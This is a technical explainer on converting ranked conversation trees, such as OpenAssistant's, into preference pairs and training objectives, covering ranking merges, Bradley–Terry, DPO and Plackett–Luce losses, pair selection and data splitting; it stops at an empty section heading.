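# Turning ranked conversation trees into preference pairs and training objectives

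## What a ranked conversation tree contains

A ranked conversation tree is a record of a dialogue with an AI assistant in which at least one message has several alternative replies, ordered from best to worst. Developers use these trees in post-training, which turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats learning from preferences as one of several parts of post-training, alongside imitating good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preferences matter most for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style and tone.

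The smallest tree is a single question with two competing answers. Conversations with more than one turn produce larger trees, because each turn is another chance to compare replies, and each reply affects what the user says next.

### Messages, threads and ranks

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a large public collection of such trees, which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and ranked through a web application. Each tree starts with one message in the role of the user. Every later message replies to the one above it, and the user and assistant roles alternate. The path from the opening message to any later message is called a thread and reads as an ordinary conversation.

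OpenAssistant, the project behind the collection, shows part of one tree on the dataset's page. In the opening message, a user asks why we can't divide by zero. Two assistant replies give different explanations. These replies are siblings, meaning alternative replies to the same message after the same history. A user responds to the second explanation by complaining that maths is confusing and bringing up irrational numbers, and an assistant explains those too. That last explanation has no replies, so it is a leaf.

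Each message in the data file has its own identifier and its parent's, which is enough to rebuild the tree from a flat table. An assistant message also has a rank among its siblings. The rank has no meaning outside that group, since the better of two poor replies gets the same rank as the better of two excellent ones.

Volunteers ranked replies by dragging them into order on a screen that showed the conversation so far. Their guidelines were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length. A reply admitting ignorance belonged below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings into one.

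The dataset's headline size of 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees is a bit misleading, because 52,159 of those trees contain only an opening message that was still waiting in a lottery for continuation. Kilcher and colleagues count 10,968 trees as complete. These hold 92,365 messages, a little over eight each on average. The file that OpenAssistant recommends for training has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages. It leaves out spam and deleted messages, which may account for the difference. When moderators remove a message, they also have to remove everything below it, however good it is.

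Kilcher and colleagues also list the settings in force late in the collection:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5 |
| Maximum replies to one message | 2 |
| User replies to collect for each assistant reply | 1 |
| Rankings required for each reply | 3 |
| Target size of a tree, in messages | 9 |

These settings varied over time, so older trees can have other shapes. The limit of two replies means that a tree grown entirely under the late settings contains no ranking of more than two replies. With a single user reply, the tree records only one of the many follow-ups that an assistant's message could lead to.

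A later release, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, covers data through November 2023. It has 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees, of which 13,854 are ready for export.

### An example tree

The small tree below is the example used from here on. U marks a user message, the other letters mark assistant replies, and a lower number means a better rank among siblings.

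```
U1
├── A1
│   └── U2
│       ├── B1
│       │   └── U4
│       │       ├── D1
│       │       └── D2
│       └── B2
├── A2
│   └── U3
│       ├── C1
│       └── C2
└── A3
```

The opening message U1 has three assistant replies, ranked from best to worst as A1, A2 and A3. The user follows A1 with U2, which has replies B1 and B2. The user follows A2 with U3, which has replies C1 and C2. The user follows B1 with U4, which has replies D1 and D2. A3 has no follow-up.

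A comparison node is a user message with at least two ranked replies, and this tree has four of them:

| Comparison node | History that the replies share | Replies, best first |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | U1 | A1, A2, A3 |
| U2 | U1, A1, U2 | B1, B2 |
| U3 | U1, A2, U3 | C1, C2 |
| U4 | U1, A1, U2, B1, U4 | D1, D2 |

The tree contains nine assistant replies, six of which are leaves: A3, B2, C1, C2, D1 and D2. B1 and C1 are each the best reply in their group, but they answer different messages after different histories, and no ranking in the tree compares them.

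### Two ways for a tree to grow

The branch under A2 exists because someone continued the conversation from a reply that was not ranked first. OpenAssistant's trees can have such branches. Its platform split the work into single steps and gave them to different volunteers, so one person might write a message, another might answer it, and a third might rank the result. In the later release, 3,102 trees were in a growing stage and 20 were in a separate ranking stage. This suggests much of the ranking came after the replies and their continuations, in which case a reply's rank could not have determined whether the conversation continued from it.

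In most per-turn collection, a person instead chats with a model, sees several replies at each turn, picks the best, and continues from there. Lambert calls this the traditional arrangement for collecting preferences at every turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes using it to collect Anthropic's helpfulness data. Crowdworkers saw two replies at a time and chose one to continue with. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons, and the base dataset has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons.

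A tree of this kind has one main path, and every rejected reply is a leaf. Four turns with two replies each give four comparison nodes, eight assistant replies and five leaves. Deleting U3, C1 and C2 would give the example tree this shape. It would then have three comparison nodes, seven replies and five leaves, and only A1 and B1, both top-ranked, would have anything below them. The discussion of shared histories covers how this selection affects later comparisons.

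Which reply counts as "preferred" depends on what the collectors asked for. In a parallel dataset, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful behaviour and pick the more harmful reply, so those conversations continue from the worse answer. Bai and colleagues also left out comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference, so a turn can be part of a conversation's history without supplying a usable comparison.

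In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used a variant with ratings. Up to four different models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from terrible to perfect, which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two sampled replies at every later turn. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

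Scores like these convert easily into ranks, but ranks omit the size of the gaps between scores. The first turn compares replies from different models, while every later turn compares two samples from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found the later replies more alike in style and content, with narrower gaps between their scores.

Both the data and the method are still in use. *PRISM-X* (2026) builds on the PRISM conversations for experiments on personalised training. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes synthetic conversations in which two assistant models answer a simulated user at each turn, an automatic score ranks the two answers, and the higher-ranked one continues the conversation.

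### From comparisons to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the method that OpenAssistant followed. This method first trains the language model on good replies, then trains a second model to predict people's rankings, and then uses the second model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the formulas below, *x* is the conversation history up to and including the latest user message, and *y* is a reply to that message. For B1 in the example tree, *x* consists of U1, A1 and U2.

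The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The policy, written π with parameters θ, is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over replies. It produces a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective rewards the policy for giving high probability to every token of the reply in the data. Kilcher and colleagues left the user's messages out of this objective, so the model learned to produce only the assistant's side. SFT can use a ranking to choose which replies to imitate, but its objective does not include rejected replies, so the model does not learn from the contrast between them and the chosen ones.

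The second step does use the contrast. A reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it reads a history and a reply and produces one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). To connect such scores with human choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that one reply beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. With *y*<sub>w</sub> for the chosen reply and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one,

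$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point means about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. The Bradley–Terry loss, which trains the reward model's parameters φ, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

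It rewards the reward model for scoring the chosen reply above the rejected one.

Writing the choice as a probability allows for disagreement, which is common. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time. The logistic curve is an assumption, but Bai and colleagues checked it against held-out data. For reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, the share of correct predictions at each score difference followed the curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

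This loss does not change if the same amount is added to the scores of all replies to one history. Ranking D1 above D2 therefore does not show whether both are good or both are bad, and nothing in the data directly compares B1 with C1. A trained reward model will still score both B1 and C1, because it uses the same parameters for every history, but it is unclear how far a comparison between those scores can be trusted.

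Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of the reinforcement learning step: get a high reward without moving far from a frozen reference model, which is normally the model as SFT left it. A constant β sets the price of moving away. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form,

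$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Let the shift *s*(*x*, *y*) be the log-probability of a reply under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[s(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The awkward part is *Z*(*x*), a sum over every possible reply, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the history alone. Two replies to the same history have the same *Z*(*x*), so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, in which *s*<sub>θ</sub> is the shift of the policy in training:

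$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The loss falls when the policy raises the chosen reply's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected reply's. The *Z* terms cancel only when both replies come from the same comparison node. Pairing B1 with C1 would leave two different *Z* terms, and the formula would no longer follow from its premises.

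At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference model, so both shifts in log-probability are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the chosen reply's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected reply's by 3. The quantity inside σ is then 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. The loss would be the same if the chosen reply's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected reply's by 6, because it depends only on the difference between the two shifts. DPO therefore doesn't require the chosen reply to become more likely.

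People wrote most of OpenAssistant's replies, whereas the standard DPO procedure uses pairs sampled from the reference model. For data from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training a reference model on the chosen replies to reduce the mismatch. Kilcher and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their models less consistently than it had improved InstructGPT. They suspected this was partly because their reward models learned from rankings of human-written replies, while OpenAI had ranked its own model's output.

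These losses use smaller pieces of the tree. The Bradley–Terry and DPO losses take pairs, each with a history, a chosen reply and a rejected one, such as B1 over B2 after U2. Losses that work on a whole ranking at once can take a ranked list of all the siblings at a node, such as A1, A2 and A3. SFT takes threads, such as the path from U1 through A1 and B1 to D1.

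## From rankings to pairs

The Bradley–Terry and DPO losses need pairs, but annotators produce rankings, and annotators who rank the same replies often disagree. At each comparison node, developers therefore merge the rankings into one order, then expand that order into pairs. Merging discards information from the individual rankings, and expanding the merged order repeats information across pairs. This repetition can make a model overfit, meaning that it memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones.

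### Merging several rankings

Kilcher and colleagues merged their volunteers' rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For every two replies, the rule counts how many annotators preferred each one. It then draws an arrow from the better reply to the worse for each majority preference, starting with the strongest and skipping any arrow that would complete a cycle. The reply that no arrow points to ranks first. That reply is then removed along with its arrows, and the process repeats to find the next.

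Their worked example has three votes on replies A, B and C. Two annotators choose the order A, B, C and the third chooses B, A, C. With the three replies to U1 from the example tree in their place, the counts are:

| Preference | Annotators for | Annotators against |
|---|---|---|
| A1 over A3 | 3 | 0 |
| A2 over A3 | 3 | 0 |
| A1 over A2 | 2 | 1 |

The two unanimous preferences go into the graph first, followed by A1 over A2. These create no cycle, so the merged order is A1, A2, A3.

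Now suppose that seven annotators vote. Three rank the replies A1, A2, A3; two rank them A2, A3, A1; and two rank them A3, A1, A2. A1 beats A2 by five votes to two, and A2 beats A3 by the same margin, but A3 beats A1 by four to three. Every reply loses to some other reply, so no order satisfies all three majorities. Ranked pairs keeps the two stronger preferences and skips the weakest, which again gives A1, A2, A3. The merged order puts A1 above A3 although four of the seven annotators preferred A3.

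The example needs seven voters because with fewer complete rankings, at least two preferences in a three-reply cycle tie for weakest. With three rankings, the number OpenAssistant required for each reply, all three majorities in such a cycle are two to one, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines which preference is dropped. Late in the project, OpenAssistant limited each message to two replies. Cycles can't occur under that limit, and the merge is a simple majority vote.

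A cycle can also suggest that the replies are about equally good. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) took this view in *CHEEMS*, where they built a benchmark and a training set for Chinese reward models. For the benchmark, annotators compared five replies to each prompt, three at a time. Each preference became an arrow between two replies, and each verdict of "equal" became two arrows in opposite directions. An algorithm then merged the replies in any cycle into one tied group, repeated this until no cycles remained, and sorted the groups. The result is a partial order, which ranks some replies and leaves others tied.

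On the three OpenAssistant votes, this procedure would tie A1 with A2, because the annotators disagreed about them, and put both above A3. On the seven votes, it would tie all three replies and leave nothing to train on. The procedure avoids training on contested preferences, but it also discards clear majorities, and one careless judgement can tie several replies.

Conflicts of this kind are common. Wen and colleagues measured a conflict ratio of 20 to 22 per cent for human annotators and 26 to 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five replies can give ten pairs, but excluding ties, their two benchmark subsets average about 6.8 and 7.3 pairs per prompt. They filtered the GPT-4o judgements, which made up a large part of their training set, with a reward model trained on human labels until no cycles remained. On prompts from real users, this raised accuracy from 74 to 82 per cent. The filter also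 brought in human preferences, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing cycles.

### What the merged order loses

After the merge, a preference that won three to nothing and one that won two to one produce identical training pairs, because the merge discards the vote counts and any record of who disagreed.

Even vote counts don't record how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90 per cent of users slightly prefer one reply, valuing it at 1 and the alternative at 0.5. The other 10 per cent find the first reply offensive and value it at −10, and the alternative at 0.5. The paper shows that DPO on pooled comparisons favours the offensive reply. That reply wins about 56 per cent of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, although its average value is −0.1.

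In a second case, half the users value two sibling replies at 6 and 1, and the other half value them at 3 and 9. The second reply has the higher average and narrowly wins the pooled comparison. Adding a third sibling that everyone values at 2 reverses the order DPO learns for the first two, even though nobody ranks the third reply first. Merging the rankings with the ranked-pairs method is less prone to this, because a third reply can change the order of the first two only by creating a cycle.

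Ties are also easily lost when rankings are turned into pairs. The labelling instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the researchers dropped those ties before training the reward model.

Soft labels are a way to keep both ties and vote counts. Let *q* be the share of annotators who preferred the first of two replies, and let Δ be the first reply's score minus the second's. The pair's loss becomes

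$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\,q\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-q)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

With *q* = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For DPO, Δ is β times the difference between the two replies' shifts. The loss is lowest where σ(Δ) equals *q*, so each vote count has its own target:

| Votes | *q* | Score difference with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 1 | No finite value; a larger difference is always better |
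| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0 |

Training on each annotator's vote as a separate pair has the same effect, since two pairs for A1 over A2 and one for A2 over A1 average to *q* = 0.67. Three votes are a small sample, so a unanimous result may not mean that everyone would agree. Adding one imaginary vote to each side changes a 3–0 vote from *q* = 1 to *q* = 0.8, which gives a finite target of 1.39.

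Soft labels also make the merge unnecessary. In the seven-vote cycle, the scores that best fit all the votes put A1 only 0.19 above A2 and 0.38 above A3. The order is the same as with ranked pairs, but the scores also reflect how close the votes were. However, *q* = 0.5 can mean either that everyone found the replies equal or that the group was split evenly. Soft labels also need the individual votes, which someone starting from OpenAssistant's merged ranks doesn't have.

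Where annotators give scores, a margin can preserve the size of a preference. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, trained reward models on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses. Their loss subtracts a multiple of the rating gap *m* from the score difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \lambda m).$$

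A pair with a wide gap then needs a large score difference to reach a low loss. The best value of λ was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine, so using the gaps did not help in every field. Bao and colleagues also found that leaving out ties during training raised accuracy. Their test pairs contained no ties either, so the test did not measure whether a model gave tied replies similar scores.

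### Expanding the order

A ranking of *K* replies contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, because each reply is paired once with every other reply. Two replies give one pair, four give six and nine give 36. In the example tree, U1 gives A1 over A2, A1 over A3 and A2 over A3. The other three nodes give B1 over B2, C1 over C2 and D1 over D2, for a total of six pairs.

For their reward models, Kilcher and colleagues adopted InstructGPT's loss, which averages over all the pairs at a node. With the replies numbered from best to worst, it is

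$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{node}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_i)-r_\phi(x,y_j)\big).$$

Here *x* is the conversation up to the user message at that node. OpenAssistant's version adds an optional term that keeps the scores from growing too large. The researchers evaluated the model only on pairs of replies with different ranks.

Dividing by the number of pairs gives every node the same weight. Without the division, a node with nine replies would count 36 times as much as a node with two. A later section discusses how equal weighting affects early and late turns.

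### Why pairs from one node overfit

The 36 pairs from nine replies are not independent. If A1 beats A2 and A2 beats A3, a consistent ranking implies that A1 beats A3. Nine replies have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent yes-or-no comparisons could carry 36. Each reply also appears in *K* − 1 pairs, so the pairs share text, and an annotator who misreads one reply can make every pair that contains it unreliable.

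Reward model errors on the CHEEMS benchmark evidently cluster on certain prompts. The best model ordered 85.7 per cent of pairs correctly on prompts from public datasets, which had about 6.8 pairs each. If its errors were independent, it would get every pair right on roughly 35 per cent of those prompts, but Wen and colleagues report 50.8 per cent.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. When the developers shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Shuffling spreads a reply's pairs over many batches, so a reply from a group of nine can take part in eight separate updates. A reward model that overfits on a second pass through the data will also overfit when replies are repeated like this within one pass.

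*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* treated all the pairs from a prompt as one item in a batch. Each batch held 64 prompts and therefore up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. Each reply therefore contributed to only one update per pass through the data. The paper reports that this eliminated the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy. It also saves computation because, with nine replies per prompt, the model reads each reply once and uses its score in eight comparisons.

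Grouping a prompt's replies in one batch still appeals to developers because it saves computation and protects against overfitting. Wen and colleagues put all of a prompt's replies in one batch where they fit and move any excess to the next. They lose some comparisons this way, but no reply appears in two batches. Even with grouping, InstructGPT's reward model overfitted quickly when its developers trained it for several passes over the data.

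Bao and colleagues dealt with the problem by removing pairs that could be deduced from others. Each scientist in their study received up to five AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientist's own paper and rated them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Five ranked hypotheses give ten pairs, but the four pairs of neighbours in the ranking imply the other six. With the implied pairs included, accuracy reached nearly 90 per cent on the training data but stayed below 60 per cent on the test data. With only the neighbouring pairs, training and test accuracy stayed close together, and test accuracy was about 61 per cent in the runs that compared base models.

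The test set also leaves out implied pairs, so it contains only neighbouring replies, which are usually the hardest to tell apart. Training data with all ten pairs includes easier ones, such as first against fifth, so part of the 30-point gap may come from those pairs. The improvement in test accuracy, from under 60 to about 61 per cent, may be small.

Batching by prompt would probably have helped. If the ten pairs were shuffled, each hypothesis took part in four updates per pass, compared with one or two when only pairs of neighbours in the ranking are kept. InstructGPT's developers removed this repetition by batching. But Bao and colleagues don't describe how they grouped pairs into batches, so they may already have kept each scientist's pairs together.

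Grouping the pairs may also solve only part of the problem. The study collected 25,139 rated hypotheses, while InstructGPT's reward data had 33,000 training prompts with at least four outputs each. A model with 14 billion parameters can memorise a small dataset over several passes however the pairs are grouped. Batching also leaves a mistaken rating in all four of its pairs. Settling the question would require training two models on the same ten pairs, one with the pairs shuffled and one with them grouped, and comparing the models on the same test set.

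### Choosing fewer pairs

Developers can select pairs in several ways. For the three replies to U1 and for a complete order of *K* replies, the common rules give:

| Rule | Pairs at U1 | Pairs from *K* replies |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | A1 over A2, A1 over A3, A2 over A3 | *K*(*K* − 1)/2 |
| Best against each other reply | A1 over A2, A1 over A3 | *K* − 1 |
| Adjacent ranks | A1 over A2, A2 over A3 | *K* − 1 |
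| Ranks at least two apart | A1 over A3 | (*K* − 1)(*K* − 2)/2 |
| Best against worst | A1 over A3 | 1 |

Dropping every implied pair leaves exactly the adjacent pairs in a complete order, but can leave other pairs in a partial order. For example, if A1 and A2 tie above A3, both A1 over A3 and A2 over A3 remain, since neither implies the other.

Adjacent pairs preserve the whole order, but they are the pairs on which annotators are most likely to disagree. They also train the middle of the ranking slowly. When all scores start out equal, each middle reply wins one pair and loses one, so its gradients cancel and only the scores of the first and last replies change at first. With all pairs from five replies, the second reply wins three comparisons and loses one, so its score starts to separate from the fourth's immediately.

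Pairing only the best response with the worst gives the clearest contrast but ignores everything in between. An experiment with image generators supports this choice. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) automatically scored groups of four images and trained with DPO on different selections from the six possible pairs in each group. Training was fastest and best with the pair that had the largest score gap, second best with all six pairs, and worst with the pair that had the smallest gap.

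For language models, pairs with the widest score gap have not always worked best. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), the best pairs usually combined a reply scoring two standard deviations above the mean with one scoring two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, such pairs gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2 per cent, about three percentage points higher than pairing the best reply with the worst. Pairs with small gaps again did poorly, although no choice of pairs made the model worse than it was before DPO.

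*AIR* (2025) favours a narrower gap of two or three points between the two replies' scores. Training on these pairs gave results 1.3 points better on average than training on pairs with smaller gaps, and 5.4 points better than training on pairs with larger ones. *AIR* also recommends that the chosen reply score at least 8, so that the model learns from a good answer rather than the better of two bad ones.

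The three results may be less contradictory than they look. The widest gap among four images is usually moderate, whereas the highest and lowest scores in a large pool are more likely to be oddities or mistakes by the scoring model. A tree resembles the four-image case because it has few replies at each node. A node needs at least eight replies before one can lie two standard deviations above the node's mean and another two below it, so the rule from *Finding the Sweet Spot* can't be applied to most human-ranked trees. OpenAssistant's trees also have ranks without scores, so a minimum gap has to be in rank or votes. Score gaps matter more in simulated dialogue trees, which a later section covers.

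Two replies that differ greatly in score can also differ in length, format and topic, and a model may learn those differences instead of what makes one reply better. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that weighs the score gap against how different the two texts are, then picks the candidate pair with the highest value. Across existing datasets, higher values were associated with better training results.

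Curri-DPO is a curriculum method that trains on several pairs from each prompt in a set order. Pattnaik et al. (2024) included OpenAssistant rankings in their data for *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the method takes four ranked replies and pairs the best with each of the others. Training starts with the best against the fourth, which should be the easiest pair, then moves to the best against the third and the best against the second. The reference model also changes between stages.

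Pattnaik et al. reported gains of up to 7.5 per cent over standard DPO with models of that time. The gains come from the whole recipe, so they don't show that this choice of pairs is better by itself. The method also needs at least three ranked replies to order pairs by difficulty, which rules out nodes from OpenAssistant's two-reply period.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* changes the method because the original difficulty levels apply only within a prompt. The best and second-best responses to one prompt may be easy to tell apart, while the best and fourth-best responses to another are hard to tell apart. The revised version puts all pairs on one scale of difficulty, which depends on the model being trained.

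More recent work makes it harder to name one best rule for selecting pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared selection methods on four benchmarks. Under DPO, random pairs gave a mean gain of 0.046, slightly more than the 0.036 from the selection rule of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that pairs with small gaps still contain useful information, but that SFT uses it better than a preference loss does. This makes sense when both replies are good, because DPO would push one of them down, while SFT can imitate the better one.

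*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) adds that a scoring method can be good at picking the best answer and still build poor pairs. Suppose a scorer always finds A1 but swaps A2 and A3. Pairing its best answer with its worst then gives A1 over A2 instead of A1 over A3. The paper also found that quite different sets of pairs can train similarly good models. Two scoring rules shared only 15 per cent of their pairs, yet the resulting models scored 0.770 and 0.758 on the paper's main answer measure.

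For a tree with two or three replies at each node, these results suggest a modest default of keeping every pair in which annotators clearly preferred one reply, grouping the pairs by node, and dropping or softening the close calls. Most of the experiments above relied on automatic scores and single prompts, so their exact thresholds may not carry over to human rankings of conversations. The next section covers losses on whole rankings, which avoid the choice of pairs.

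### Splitting held-out data by tree

To detect overfitting, developers need test data that wasn't used in training. Splitting the pairs at random doesn't provide this. If a developer randomly holds out one pair in ten and A1 over A3 lands in the test set, there is an 81 per cent chance that the training set contains both A1 over A2 and A2 over A3, which together imply the answer. Even when one of those pairs is missing, the model may have learned to give A1's exact text a high score, which helps it on the test pair.

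Removing implied pairs does not solve this. A1 over A2 and A2 over A3 don't imply each other, but both contain A2. If a random split puts the first pair in the training set and the second in the test set, a model that memorised a low score for A2 may wrongly prefer A3. A random split can distort test accuracy in either direction, though the usual danger is that it looks too high.

Splitting by comparison node keeps siblings together, but it can still leak information between training and test sets when nodes from the same tree land in both. The history for D1 and D2 contains the full text of B1, so if node U4 is in the training set and U2 is in the test set, the training data includes a conversation that continues from B1. If annotators always continue from the reply they prefer, that continuation alone reveals that B1 beat B2. The split therefore has to keep each whole tree on one side.

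Different trees can also overlap, because two users may open with nearly the same question or one user may write many similar ones. For InstructGPT, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another, allowed at most 200 prompts per user, and kept all of a user's data in the same split. The equivalent for conversation trees is to group near-duplicate opening messages before splitting, and to group by author as well if the aim is to predict how the model will do with new people.

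The same grouping by tree applies to error bars. A test set of 5,000 pairs from 1,000 trees contains closer to 1,000 independent observations than 5,000. Resampling whole trees, with all their pairs, accounts for this, while resampling single pairs makes small differences between reward models look more certain than they are.

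## Losses on whole rankings

A listwise loss treats the whole ranking of the siblings at a node as one training example, so nobody has to choose which pairs to keep. Listwise losses usually start from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of any length.

### From one comparison to a ranking

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best reply from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At every step, the chance of picking a reply is proportional to the exponential of its score. With *K* replies numbered from best to worst,

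$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r(x,y_j)}.$$

The negative logarithm of this probability can train a reward model directly. The DPO version comes from the same substitution as before, with β[*s*(*x*, *y*) + log *Z*(*x*)] in place of the reward. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. As with pairs, the *Z*(*x*) factor cancels, this time at every step of the ranking. Writing *u*<sub>k</sub> for β*s*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *y*<sub>k</sub>), the loss for one node is

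$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{u_j}}.$$

When *K* is 2 there is only one choice to make, and its probability is

$$\frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}} = \sigma(u_1-u_2),$$

which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose A1, A2 and A3 have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A1 ranks first with probability *e*²/(*e*² + *e* + 1), or about 0.665. A2 then ranks above A3 with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.731. The order A1, A2, A3 therefore has a probability of about 0.486. Multiplying the three Bradley–Terry probabilities instead gives 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731, or about 0.471.

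The gap arises because the pairs share replies. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a race. Each reply draws a random finishing time, with higher scores tending to give faster times, and the ranking is the order of finish. A1 has the same time in both of its comparisons. If it beat A2, it probably drew a fast time, so it is also more likely to have beaten A3. With these scores, the chance that A1 beat A3 rises from 0.881 to 0.910 given that it beat A2. The product of pairs leaves out this dependence, as if A1 drew a new time for each opponent.

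The difference is larger when all three scores are equal. As Yamashita and colleagues point out, A1 then beats both others with probability 1/3, while multiplying the two pairwise probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/4. Independent comparisons can also form cycles, which a ranking cannot. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, they would form a cycle about 13 per cent of the time.

The two losses also push on the replies differently. At the start of DPO training all scores are zero, and a small training step changes them in these proportions:

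| Loss at U1 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| Sum over all three pairs | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The Plackett–Luce loss changes the middle reply's score from the first training step. It also lowers the last reply's score more than it raises the first reply's, because the last reply loses at every stage of the ranking, while the first takes part in only one.

### Rankings with gaps

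Yamashita and colleagues built their method for rankings with missing comparisons. They trained models on tasks with several automatic checks, such as programs that must pass a set of tests. One program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a test that the other fails, neither is ranked above the other. The loss adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that fit the known comparisons.

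The same calculation also works for ties. If annotators tie A1 and A2 above A3, two complete orders fit, and under the scores above, their probabilities add up to 0.486 + 0.216, or about 0.70. The loss then depends only on the probability that A3 comes last. A soft label of 0.5 would instead pull the scores of A1 and A2 together, which makes sense if the annotators found them equally good but not if they couldn't decide.

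The paper also has a fairly clean test of the joint likelihood, because one of its baselines applies DPO to every pair in the same partial order. These are the percentages of problems on which a model passed every check:

| Test | Joint likelihood | DPO on all the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python problems), Qwen3-0.6B | 44.7 | 39.7 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| APPS Introductory (programming problems) | 25.9 | 21.7 |
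| IFM5 (instructions with several constraints) | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| MulDimIF (instructions with several constraints) | 90.1 | 89.0 |

The APPS result comes from one training run, and the other results are averages of three. The DPO baseline's runs on MBPP with the smaller model had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the five-point lead there is probably real. The lead on instruction following is small. The coding runs compared eight fresh replies per prompt, all graded by programs, which gives a listwise loss more information than two or three human-ranked siblings would. The extra computation added less than 0.1 per cent to training time in the coding experiments, so training time is no reason to avoid the joint loss for groups of this size.

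### Weighting pairs by their place in the list

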